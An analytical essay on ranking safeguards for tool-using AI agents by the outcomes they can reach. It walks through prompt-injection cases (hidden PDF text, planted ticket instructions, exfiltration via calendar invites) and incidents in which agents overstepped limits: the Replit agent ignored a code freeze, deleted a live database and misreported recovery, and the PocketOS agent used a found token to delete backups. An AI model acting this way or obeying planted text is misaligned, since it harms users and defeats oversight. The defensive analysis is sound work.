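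Suppose an online retailer with 400,000 customers runs a support agent. The agent reads customers' tickets, looks up and changes orders in the order database, sends email and issues refunds. Nobody approves its individual actions. When a customer attaches a file to a ticket, a separate program called a file parser extracts the text and passes it to the agent.

The retailer's managers, engineers and support staff agree on three unacceptable outcomes:

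- the retailer loses the order database and every backup of it
- outsiders get the personal details of more than 1,000 customers
- the agent pays out more than $500,000 in refunds it should not have made

None of these requires an attacker, so the list also covers the agent's own mistakes. It includes thresholds because the retailer can tolerate an occasional misdirected email or undeserved refund. The retailer can also use the thresholds to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. For example, a limit on refunds won't stop every undeserved one, but it can keep the total below $500,000.

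### Two shortcuts

Before mapping everything the agent can reach, the retailer could try a quicker test. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. The only reliable remedy is to remove one of the three. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker who fails can try again.

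Companies can easily overlook an agent's ability to send data out. Stolen data can leave in the web address of an image that a tool loads or a link that the user clicks. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2025) includes an attack on the agent in Notion, a note-taking service. A PDF contained instructions in hidden white text for the agent to put a client list into a web address and look the address up with its search tool, which most people would have classed as read-only.

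The retailer's agent has all three properties, so the test correctly identifies the risk of a leak. But Willison's *Prompt injection* series (2025) acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent can delete a database or pay out refunds without sending private data anywhere, so it could pass the test and still cause the retailer's other two outcomes.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two covers more. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session:

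- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

If an agent needs all three properties at once, a person must approve its actions, or the company needs another reliable check. Meta gives examples of agents that each lack one property. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's details, but asks before it books anything. A research assistant browses freely in a browser with no logins. An internal coding agent changes live systems, but reads only material from authors the company trusts.

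The retailer's agent also fails this test, which, unlike the previous one, covers deleted records and false refunds. Willison liked the rule because it covers such harms, but then noticed that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as "safe", although that pair can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to those could only change things of little importance. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

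Ayzenberg's answer is reasonable, but the company still has to decide which systems matter, and it can hardly do that without thinking about outcomes. The internal coding agent also satisfies the rule, even though it could wipe a live database by mistake. When an agent breaks the rule, as the retailer's does, the company can't tell from the rule which tool to restrict first. The retailer could have a person approve every action, but then the agent would save it little.

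### Adding up the tools

Another quick method is to score each tool for how dangerous it is and add up the scores, but many low-risk tools can then outscore one dangerous tool. For example, the framework for banks in *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives a weight of 0.5 to a tool that only reads internal data, 1 to one that only reads external data, 2.5 to one that makes reversible changes, and 5 to one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer. Eleven tools for reading internal data therefore add up to 5.5, more than one tool for sending money that the bank can't get back.

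Narayanan and Nagaraj call this the dominance problem and illustrate it with a simulated bank that runs 17 agents. One of them indexes the bank's documents with 60 read-only tools. A simple risk score multiplies an agent's impact (1 to 10) by its autonomy (1 to 5) and adds the tool weights:

simple score = impact × autonomy + sum of tool weights

The indexer has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1, so its score is 2 × 1 + 60 × 0.5 = 32. That would make it the eighth riskiest of the 17, ahead of an agent that warns when the bank exceeds its trading limits, which scores 30.5.

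To fix this, they cap the tool total at 20 and give it less influence:

adjusted score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × capped tool total

The indexer's score falls to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, well below the alarm agent's 16.4. With these settings, the number of tools alone cannot move a low-impact agent out of the lowest tier.

Even with the cap, the formula gives a sensible order only if somebody has already worked out what each agent could do. The indexer's capped tool total is still 20, against 13 for the agent that executes trades. The trading agent ranks higher overall only because somebody rated its impact at 10 and its autonomy at 5. With the indexer's ratings of 2 and 1, it would score 6.4, below the indexer. If a manager carelessly gave the same ratings to an agent with a single wire-transfer tool, it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, about a third of the indexer's score.

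The framework's map of agents is more useful for that. It has an arrow from each agent to any agent that uses its output. If an agent fails its tests, the framework blocks every agent downstream of it, regardless of their scores. In the simulation, one failure blocked six agents and left ten running. The same reasoning applies inside a single agent. A ticket can lead to a deleted database if there is a path between them through the agent's tools, however many harmless tools the agent also has. Narayanan and Nagaraj treat each agent as a single point, so the retailer needs a more detailed map that shows the tools.

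### Describing each tool

For each tool, the retailer asks whether it could undo the tool's effect, whether the effect reaches anyone besides the current user, and whether the effect gives anyone new access. These questions come from *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), which uses them to grade what an agent did in a simulated attack. A company can also answer them before it switches the agent on.

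Owiredu-Ashley's scale runs from L0, for no harm, to L6. An attempt that a control blocked is L1. An action that affects only the user is L2 if it's reversible and L3 if it isn't. L4 means the effect reached another person or a shared system, and L5 means somebody gained new access. L6 is for a series of increasingly harmful actions, such as copying files out and then deleting them. The grade for an attack is the worst level the agent reached, so a long list of harmless actions can't add up to a high grade.

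To apply the scale, Owiredu-Ashley recorded the properties of 24 office tools for handling email, calendars and files. Deleting a file counts as irreversible because the cloud drive in the test had no way to restore one. The email tool's reach depends on the recipient, so a company assessing its agent should record the widest reach possible. An email tool that accepts any address should therefore be recorded as able to affect anyone.

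Fourteen of the 24 tools only read data, so they automatically get L0. This makes sense when grading a finished attack, because the harm occurs when the data leaves. But a map of the agent's reach has to include these tools, because the agent can leak only what it can read. The retailer therefore also records what each tool shows the agent and who could have written that content.

| Tool | Can the retailer undo it? | Whom can it affect? | Can it give new access? | What does it show the agent? |
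|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Nothing to undo | Nobody directly | No | Text and files from anyone |
| Look up orders | Nothing to undo | Nobody directly | No | Every customer's name, address and purchases |
| Change orders | Not if the backups go too | Every customer | Yes, its login can create other logins | Confirmation of the change |
| Send email | No | Any address | No | Confirmation of sending |
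| Issue refunds | Partly | The retailer and whoever gets the money | No | Confirmation of payment |

The agent only needs to change the delivery address on a customer's order. But its tool runs any command the agent writes, using an administrator's login that also works on the backups. The table has to describe what the login allows, because the agent may not stay within the tool's intended use. Willison describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which the agent couldn't open a file of credentials with its file viewer, so it used a command-line tool that the restriction didn't cover.

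It can also be hard to tell who wrote something, because text written by strangers can end up in internal systems. In another attack in Willison's collection, a company's support system automatically turned customers' emails into tickets in Jira, which its programmers used to track their work. A programmer asked a coding agent to look at one of these tickets, which contained disguised instructions to find a secret access token and send it to a website.

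*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that every tool declare its scope, inputs, outputs, side effects and risk level, and that sensitive tools let people preview an action and roll it back. The declarations would fill in much of the retailer's table, though the retailer would still have to check them against what each login permits.

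### Drawing the paths

The retailer can now draw a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. The points are the places where outside text comes in, the agent, its tools, their logins, and the data and money at the far end. An arrow means that one thing can influence or operate the next. One path for the retailer is:

ticket → agent → order tool → administrator login → order database and backups

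*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, draws similar paths, such as one from an attacker's web page through a harmful command to an altered system file. It also marks the arrows that a defence could cut.

Software can help find the paths. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL, a program that works out possible attacks from a list of facts and rules. For each application, they record which agents take input from users, which tools each agent has, how agents pass information to each other, and which outside services they contact. The rules then combine these facts. In plain words, the retailer's rules might be:

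1. If anyone can write a ticket and the agent reads tickets, then anyone can instruct the agent.
2. If anyone can instruct the agent and the agent can delete the database, then anyone can delete the database.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, where it produced multi-step attacks. Their facts also show whether information passes through an agent's long-term memory. If the retailer's agent had such a memory, text planted in a ticket today could influence how the agent handles another customer's ticket next month.

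The arrows that pass through the language model are the difficult ones. In ordinary software, an analyst can follow data from where it enters to where it ends up. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this doesn't work well for agents, because an agent may summarise or translate hostile text, or let it affect which tool to use next without copying any of it.

A simple way to map an agent's reach is to assume that anything it reads could lead to anything it can do. This exaggerates what an attacker could achieve, but it also covers cases where the agent misreads an honest request. Under this assumption, telling the agent to ignore instructions in tickets doesn't remove any arrows from the map. To remove one, the retailer has to make a change outside the model, such as removing a tool or adding a check that the agent can't skip.

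The assumption produces a lot of paths, so the team needs details that show which ones are dangerous. A command that deletes a table is fairly harmless in a test program that only engineers run, but dangerous behind a public ticket form. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes a program that looks for sensitive operations in an agent's code and records where each operation's inputs come from, which checks could block it, what privileges it has and what effects it has outside the agent.

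### Tracing back from each outcome

An agent with five tools can make 780 different sequences of up to four tool calls. The retailer can avoid checking each sequence by starting from each outcome on its list and working out what would have to happen just before it.

The order database would be lost for good only if the agent deleted both the live copy and the backups, which it can do with the administrator login. An attacker's ticket, a hostile attachment or a misread request could each lead the agent to do this, but it would need the login in every case, so the login is the choke point.

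To leak data, the agent has to read many customers' records and put them where outsiders can see them. Email is the obvious route, but the agent can also edit orders, and customers can see the notes on their own orders. An attacker could therefore have it paste other customers' details into the notes on the attacker's order. Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack on a connector for Supabase, a database service. As Willison describes it, a support ticket contained instructions for a coding agent to read a table of secret tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker could read.

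Blocking one route out would leave the other open. Both start with the agent looking up thousands of records unrelated to the ticket, so the lookup tool is the choke point for a leak.

The refund tool won't pay back more than an order's total, but this is a weak safeguard because the agent can change the total. Somebody who bought a $10 mug could have the agent raise the total to $10,000 and then refund that amount. The agent might also misread a product recall notice and refund every order from the past month at its correct price. The refund tool is the only step these two routes share.

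The administrator login is on at least one route to each of the three outcomes. A team that assessed the tools one at a time would probably have listed the login as a danger to the database and missed its part in leaks and refunds.

Some of the paths on the graph may not work in practice. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five popular open-source coding agents. Its system drew a graph of each agent's components, including known or suspected weaknesses and built-in defences. It then looked for paths from outside input to critical operations and tried each one on the running agent. It found an average of 14 paths per agent, and about 63% of them led to a real security violation, giving 44 vulnerabilities in total. The process took about 40 minutes per agent.

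The retailer could run a similar test by planting harmless instructions in tickets on a copy of its system. It should be slow to rule out a path because a test fails, since the same attack might work with different wording. It would also have to add some paths by hand, because AgentLens looks for routes through weaknesses, and the retailer's order tool does exactly what its programmers intended.

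### Scoring the outcomes

The retailer can score its outcomes with CCE's formula after adapting the criteria to a shop. It replaces the area that loses power with the number of people affected, the breadth of an attack with its spread through the retailer's systems, and system integrity with the integrity of the records. The weights and the possible ratings of 0, 1, 3 or 5 stay the same.

| Criterion | Weight | Database destroyed | Records leaked | Refunds drained |
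|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Record integrity | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Points out of 70 | | 54 | 28 | 18 |
| Score | | 77% | 40% | 26% |

Losing the database would stop the retailer from filling orders for weeks and might bankrupt it. The warehouse and the accounts department use the same records, so the loss gets a 3 for spread. A leak could expose every customer's details, but the shop would stay open and the records would still be correct. The leak gets a 1 for safety because a stalker might find somebody's address. If the agent drained the refund account, few customers would notice, but the accountants would have to work out which refunds were real.

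A score of 40% seems too low for a leak that exposes every customer. The score is low because of the duration criterion, which the laboratory's experts chose for power cuts, where the harm mostly ends when power returns. A leak hardly interrupts the service, but the exposure can't be undone once other people have the data.

The retailer can replace duration with irreversibility, which rates how much of the harm it could undo. The leak then gets a 5 instead of a 1:

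3(5) + 3(5) + 3(1) + 2(1) + 2(1) + 1(3) = 40

Dividing 40 by 70 gives 57%. The retailer also has to rate the other outcomes on the new criterion. The destroyed database gets a 5 because no backups are left, so its score stays at 77%. The refunds get a 3 because the banks can recover some of the money, so their score rises from 26% to 34%. The retailer could instead keep duration and add irreversibility as a seventh criterion with a weight of 3, for a maximum of 85 points. The scores would then be 81% for the database, 51% for the leak and 32% for the refunds.

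The retailer should be a little suspicious of this change, because it altered the formula after seeing a result it didn't like. It can check the change by trying other weights. Freeman and colleagues write that weights usually run from 1 to 3. With duration in the formula, an extreme choice, such as 1 each for people affected and safety and 3 for record integrity, could put the refunds ahead of the leak. With irreversibility instead, no combination of weights from 1 to 3 changes the order of the three outcomes. The order still depends on the ratings, which the retailer's staff chose.

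### Ranking four safeguards

The retailer's engineers are considering four safeguards but can't build them all at once. One is to patch the file parser, which has a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.3. The parser runs in a sealed compartment that has no network connection or logins and is wiped after every file. The other three safeguards would limit what the agent can do.

A severity ranking puts the patch first, because the parser has the only flaw with a severity score. To rank by reachable consequence, the retailer sorts the safeguards by the worst outcome each one addresses.

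| Safeguard | Place by severity | Worst outcome it addresses | Place by reachable consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database login, with backups under a separate login | Not listed | Database destroyed (77%) | 1 |
| Email only to the ticket's own customer | Not listed | Records leaked (57%) | 2 |
| Cap on refunds | Not listed | Refunds drained (34%) | 3 |
| Patch for the file parser | 1 | None | 4 |

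If two safeguards address the same worst outcome, the retailer can compare the next-worst outcome each one addresses. It shouldn't add up the scores of all the outcomes a safeguard affects, because then a safeguard against several minor losses could outrank one that prevents a disaster, just as the 60 read-only tools outweighed more dangerous ones.

With a read-only login, the agent can't delete the database, whatever instructions a ticket contains. It also can't raise an order's total before a refund or hide stolen data in the order notes, so this safeguard helps with all three outcomes. Keeping the backups under a separate login protects them if an engineer later gives the agent write access again. However, a read-only login also stops the agent from changing a delivery address. The retailer could pass those requests to its staff, or build a small tool that changes only the address on the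 order the ticket is about.

Limiting email to the customer who filed the ticket doesn't stop an attacker who files one, because the agent could still email them everyone's records. On its own, the limit mainly prevents mistakes, such as sending a spreadsheet to the wrong address, and attacks that need a different recipient. To prevent this attack, the retailer has to make the lookup tool return only the orders of the customer who filed the ticket. The tool should identify that customer from their sign-in, since anyone can claim to be somebody else in the text of a ticket.

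Willison finds that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. For a support agent, it's probably easier to restrict its access to data, because its job is to reply to strangers. The agent may also have ways to send data that the retailer hasn't thought of. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, an agent that had lost its email tool sent the information out in a calendar invitation. The email limit should therefore rank second only if the retailer also restricts the lookup tool.

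A cap on each refund wouldn't achieve much, since an attacker could file hundreds of tickets. A cap on the daily total works better. If the agent can pay out no more than $5,000 a day, losses would take 100 days to reach $500,000. Accountants who check the refunds every month would find the problem after a loss of at most $155,000, which is still large but below the amount the retailer decided it could not accept. If the cap takes only an hour to set up, the retailer could reasonably do it on the first day, even though it ranks third.

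The patch comes last because the flaw gives an attacker no new path to any of the three outcomes. An attacker who took over the parser could make it pass any text to the agent, but could have typed the same text into the ticket. The patch would rank higher if the parser stored other customers' files, or if the agent trusted text from the parser more than from a ticket, for example by treating an attached invoice as proof of payment. Otherwise the retailer can install it with the next routine update.

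This comparison is a little unfair to CVSS because it uses only the base score. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed*, Christopher Turner, a senior adviser to NIST's national database, calls it "simply incorrect" to rely on the base metrics alone. The score would fall if the retailer revised the parser's impact answers to reflect the sealed compartment. It would reach 0 if the retailer could truthfully answer "none" to all six questions about damage.

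With the score revised, both rankings would show that the patch can wait. The other three safeguards would still be missing from the severity list, because none of them fixes a listed flaw. Listing prompt injection as a flaw in the agent wouldn't help much, because all three safeguards limit the damage from that one flaw and would therefore have the same score. The retailer would still need its list of outcomes to decide which to build first.

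## What do experiments on agents show?

Experiments support the retailer's general approach of limiting what its agent's tools can do. They provide much less evidence about which limit to build first, because most record whether an attack succeeded, not how much harm it did. Owiredu-Ashley's July 2026 study, which introduced the L0 to L6 scale for grading an agent's actions, is an exception.

### Grading attacks by their effects

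Owiredu-Ashley used AgentDojo, a simulated environment that plants an attacker's instructions in the data an agent's tools return. The agent worked with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. It received an ordinary office task, such as creating a lunch event, and came across one of five planted instructions. One instruction was to delete a file. The other four involved outsiders, and two of those also told the agent to delete something afterwards.

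The study covered four models and 410 scored episodes, each a single run of one task, and cost under $15 in total. It tested two defences. One puts markers around untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. The other removes dangerous tools before the agent starts, and Owiredu-Ashley could test it only on GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model. A program graded the episodes and counted only actions that advanced the attacker's goal, so it would have scored an unrelated mistake as L0.

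GPT-4o mini caused all the harm.

| Runs with GPT-4o mini | Episodes | L0 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50 | 15 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 48% |
| Untrusted text marked | 50 | 19 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| No defence (separate test) | 55 | 28 | 3 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Dangerous tools removed | 55 | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Removing tools cut attack success to zero by AgentDojo's count, but AgentDojo checked for an email to the attacker, so it missed the one episode in which the agent used a calendar invitation instead. That episode proves that this can happen, but the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10%.

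Attack success fell from 48% (24 episodes) to 40% (20 episodes) with the text marked, while episodes at the two worst levels rose from one to three. Four episodes are too few to support Owiredu-Ashley's conclusion that the attacks this defence failed to stop became more dangerous. If the markers had no effect on these episodes, each would be equally likely to occur with or without them, and a split at least as uneven as 3–1, in either direction, would happen about 62% of the time. The fall in attack success could easily be chance too.

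The first row of the table is a better argument for grading actions. AgentDojo counted 24 successful attacks, but the agent did something harmful in 35 episodes. Some of the harmful episodes it didn't count were probably two-step attacks that the agent only half finished. Still, the grades wouldn't have changed a company's choice between the two defences, because removing tools works far better by either measure.

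Owiredu-Ashley also had three newer models grade 188 of the episodes from a plain description of what the agent did. Their grades agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But all three models graded every L6 chain as L4. There were only three such chains, and the L4 grades may be right. L6 is supposed to require actions of increasing severity, but the study's list of tools puts emailing an outsider at L4 and deleting an email at L3, so sending a message out and then deleting it is a decrease in severity.

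### Newer models and completed tasks

The other three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, never took a harmful action in 200 episodes, half of them with no defence. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) reports a similar result from a small pilot, in which GPT-5.2 followed none of 20 planted instructions. Both studies used one well-known form of attack, and neither tested attacks tailored to the model or defence. Their results for the defences therefore mostly describe older agents.

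Shavit rescored AgentDojo's published runs of GPT-4o on 76 tasks and reports how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed under each defence, which Owiredu-Ashley doesn't. With no defence, attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time, and the agent completed 67.1% of its tasks when nobody was attacking. Marking untrusted text lowered attack success only to 40.2%. Having a model choose the relevant tools beforehand lowered it to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of its tasks, so this restriction didn't measurably reduce task completion.

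### Exposing risky tools only when the task needs them

Choosing the tools once, at the start, leaves a risky tool available for the whole task. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a method called risk-aware causal gating, which decides before every step what the agent can see. Each tool comes with a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. A program uses these descriptions to find the route to the user's goal with the lowest score:

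score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The company sets λ, the weight on risk, according to how much it wants to avoid risk. With λ at 2, a one-step route through a high-risk tool scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the program would choose a route of five low-risk steps, which scores 5. With λ at 0.5, the one-step route scores 3, so the program would choose that one.

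The program then shows the agent only the next tool on the route. It hides a risky tool until a trusted step has authorised it. For example, the agent can't see the tool for sending email until something other than the text of a message has confirmed the recipient. If no trusted step can authorise a tool, the program asks a person for help.

The main baseline was causal filtering, an earlier method by the same researchers that also shows the agent only the next tool the task needs but doesn't account for risk. They tested both methods on 182 tasks with a library of 100 tools. The agent was a simple program that always obeyed a planted instruction if it could see the tool the instruction called for.

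| What the agent can see | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool | 100% | 100% |
| The ten tools that best match the request's keywords | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool it could run at that moment | 75% | 100% |
| The next tool needed (causal filtering) | 25% | 100% |
| The next tool needed, with risk gating (λ = 2) | 0% | 100% |
| The next tool needed, with risk gating (λ = 0.5) | 0% | 89% |

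With the lower λ, the program kept choosing unauthorised risky shortcuts, and those tasks failed. Iyer and Suresh Babu repeated the main comparison with seven language models, and attacks again fell from 25% to 0% for every model. The models still completed every task that needed an authorised risky tool, but they processed about 17% more text.

Such uniform results reflect the test more than the models. Two of the seven models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never took a harmful action in Owiredu-Ashley's study, even without a defence. The 25% comes from 20 of the 80 attack tasks, which the researchers wrote so that a risky tool was the shortest route. The models also had to pick a tool at every step wherever the hosting service could enforce this. The 0% follows from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that isn't available. When planted text could forge the authorisation,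 attack success returned to 25%.

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tested a similar restriction on AgentDojo, a benchmark built by other researchers. GPT-4o mini could see every tool, but the core of the operating system blocked calls to any the task didn't need. The restriction cut the attack success rate from 48% to 7%, with 747 attacked runs in each set-up. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%. That drop isn't statistically significant, but a test with only 37 tasks could easily miss a real drop, and most companies would notice a loss of ten points. Alhindi also took the permitted tools from AgentDojo's own solutions, and it would be hard to choose them better.

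Every attack that still succeeded used only tools the task needed. About half paid the attacker with the payment tool that the agent needed for paying a bill. Hiding unneeded tools can't prevent these attacks, so a company also needs limits on what each tool can do, like the retailer's daily cap on refunds.

A second experiment by Alhindi comes closer to testing the practice of tracing paths to an outcome. It used a team of five agents that processed a firm's invoices. Each agent satisfied Meta's Rule of Two on its own, but a map of how text moved between them showed that a supplier's email could influence agents able to approve payments or change bank details. When Alhindi planted a note in an email, the team changed the supplier's bank details in 7 of 40 runs. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the email with a simple program that extracted four fields from each invoice, and the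 bank details changed in none of 40 runs. The map had predicted both the problem and the fix, but the experiment covered only one team and one email.

### Moving risky tools down the search results

Some agents choose from thousands of tools, so a search program first picks a handful that seem to fit the request. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, reordered the search results. They rated 6,108 tools from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical) and trained a small model to predict a tool's risk from its description. The new ranking subtracts a multiple of the predicted risk from the tool's relevance. A stricter version adds rules, such as normally allowing at most one tool rated 3 or higher in the top five.

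The baseline was an existing search program that considers only relevance. These are the results for 1,000 requests and a library of 2,032 tools:

| Ranking | Share of top five rated 3 or higher | Share rated 4 or 5 | Requests needing a risky tool that get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing search program | 17.6% | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Retrained for relevance only | 18.8% | 9.7% | 66% |
| Relevance minus risk | 14.5% | 6.2% | 49% |
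| Relevance minus risk, with rules | 7.3% | 1.9% | 40% |

Li and colleagues didn't run an agent, so we don't know how many fewer tasks one would complete with the filtered list. The last column is the nearest substitute, and it suggests that the drop could be large. Among requests that needed a risky tool, the share with a suitable one in the top five fell from 66% to 40%. The researchers also examined six requests closely, and the filtered list lacked at least one needed tool for each. For one investment request, it contained one of the four needed. Overall relevance was still better than with the existing program, so most of the loss is in tasks that need risky tools.

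The risk ratings are also rough. Language models generated most of them, and a human expert who rated 150 of the tools gave exactly the same rating for only 60%. Each tool gets one rating regardless of the request or the login it uses, so this method would miss the danger of the retailer's order tool if the tool's description mentioned only changing addresses. Causal gating has a similar weakness because it relies on someone labelling each tool's risk correctly. Both methods rank tools rather than starting from the outcomes a particular company can't accept.

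### Harm without an attacker

Newer models still act unsafely when nobody is attacking them. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) took 157 records of agents whose ordinary work had become risky, changed one feature of each record at a time, and asked 20 models for the next step. When there was no safe way to do what the user asked, the leading commercial models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases.

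In one variation, Shang and colleagues removed any chance to review an action before it took effect. Of the cases a model had handled safely in the original version, 52.3% became unsafe. This could happen without the models behaving any worse, since some actions are safe only because someone will check them first. But the models often failed to make up for the missing check.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a safeguard against another kind of accident, in which a user wrongly accuses an agent of a mistake and the agent damages correct work while trying to fix it. Researchers blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence of a problem or the user confirmed a second time. The rate of damaging corrections fell from 41.9% to 11.9%. Simply telling the agent to find evidence before undoing anything did nearly as well, at 13.2%. A written rule may be enough for some honest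 mistakes, though the experiment didn't test whether an attacker could persuade the agent to ignore it.

### The missing trial

Like the evidence from industry, published experiments don't seem to show whether ranking safeguards by consequence leads to less harm than ranking them by severity. Martinuz and Ceravolo compared two rankings under the same budget, but the rankings were for choosing which software flaws to examine. Experiments on methods of analysis usually measure what people find. For example, in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students tried STPA and two older methods. STPA identified safety requirements best and took the longest, but nobody built the systems to see whether the extra requirements prevented accidents.

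The tabletop game Decisions & Disruptions is a useful model for a trial. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) describes a game in which teams of five to eight people defend a small utility company. Teams get $100,000 of game money in each of four rounds to spend on safeguards, and face attacks that follow a fixed script.

For AI agents, researchers could invent a company like the retailer and offer each team about thirty possible safeguards, including patches, tighter permissions and spending caps. Each safeguard would take a stated number of engineering hours. Researchers would randomly assign teams to rank by severity, by consequence or by their own judgment, and give each team 100 hours, including time spent on ranking. Teams in the severity group should be free to adjust the scores to the company's set-up, as FIRST recommends.

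The researchers would then build each team's version of the system and run the agent in each through the same simulated year of honest requests, confusing requests and attacks. They would count the money lost, the records exposed or destroyed, and the ordinary requests the agent completed. They should also record harm that only luck prevented. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which an agent tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account held $4,825.33.

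The choice of attacks could decide the result, because a test using only attacks on published flaws would probably favor the severity group, while one using only attacks through support tickets would probably favor the consequence group. People with no stake in either method should therefore set the mix before the teams begin, preferably using records of real incidents, and report the losses from each kind of attack separately.

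Computing costs shouldn't be an obstacle, since Owiredu-Ashley's episodes cost less than four cents each. Finding enough people would be harder. Suppose half of the severity teams' agents caused an unacceptable outcome during the simulated year, compared with a fifth of the consequence teams'. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference, the trial would need about 39 teams in each of those two groups, or 312 people in teams of four. By comparison, an early analysis of Decisions & Disruptions in CREST's *cyber security decisions* covered 52 players. Using individual engineers instead of teams would reduce the total to 78 people, but would remove the discussions between engineers and security staff that CCE depends on.

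## Would it have ranked real agent incidents correctly?

Until somebody runs such a trial, real incidents are the next best check on the two rankings. The useful questions about each incident are whether there was a flaw with a severity score, what the agent could reach, which ranking would have pointed to the danger beforehand, and what would have stopped the harm. The timing matters because a score that appears after the damage can't help anybody decide what to build first.

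### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent when it deleted the live database, even though he had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that restoring the database from an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data manually. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes the loss as permanent. The monitor labels its summary as AI-generated, so Fortune's account is probably more reliable.

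Severity scoring had no vulnerability to score here, because the agent did its damage with access it already had. Lemkin had clearly thought about the consequence. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying the freeze was "specifically designed to prevent" this kind of damage. But the freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". CCE defines an outcome worth engineering against in similar terms. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data, and built a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases would have prevented the loss even if the agent ignored every instruction.

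Nine months later, something similar happened to PocketOS, whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups. The agent was working in staging, a test version of the system, when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, and used it to delete a storage volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups) in 9 seconds* reports that Railway required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

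The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS eventually got the data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, which cautions that some details come from the chatbot's own account.

Ranking by reachable consequence would have put this outcome first, and the retailer's first safeguard, backups under a separate login, would have kept a copy safe. But PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed this kind of access. A team that listed only the tools it had given the agent would have concluded that the agent couldn't reach anything outside staging. The map of an agent's reach therefore has to include credentials the agent could find, as well as those it was given.

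### EchoLeak and a missing check

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant, can read a company's emails, stored files, internal documents and Teams chats, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers disclosed in June 2025, let an attacker make Copilot reveal some of that data by sending an email. The recipient didn't have to click on anything.

Severity scoring handled this flaw well. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it a Critical base score of 9.3. In an assessment reproduced by GCVE (2025), CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total, but knew of no exploitation. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence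 of malicious use and says customers did not need to act.

For those customers, however, the score came too late to affect any decision. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) dates the fix to May, and the entry with the score appeared on 11 June. The score may have led Microsoft to fix the flaw sooner, but companies that used Copilot had nothing left to rank. They could still decide which files Copilot should be able to read, but the 9.3 score didn't help them do that.

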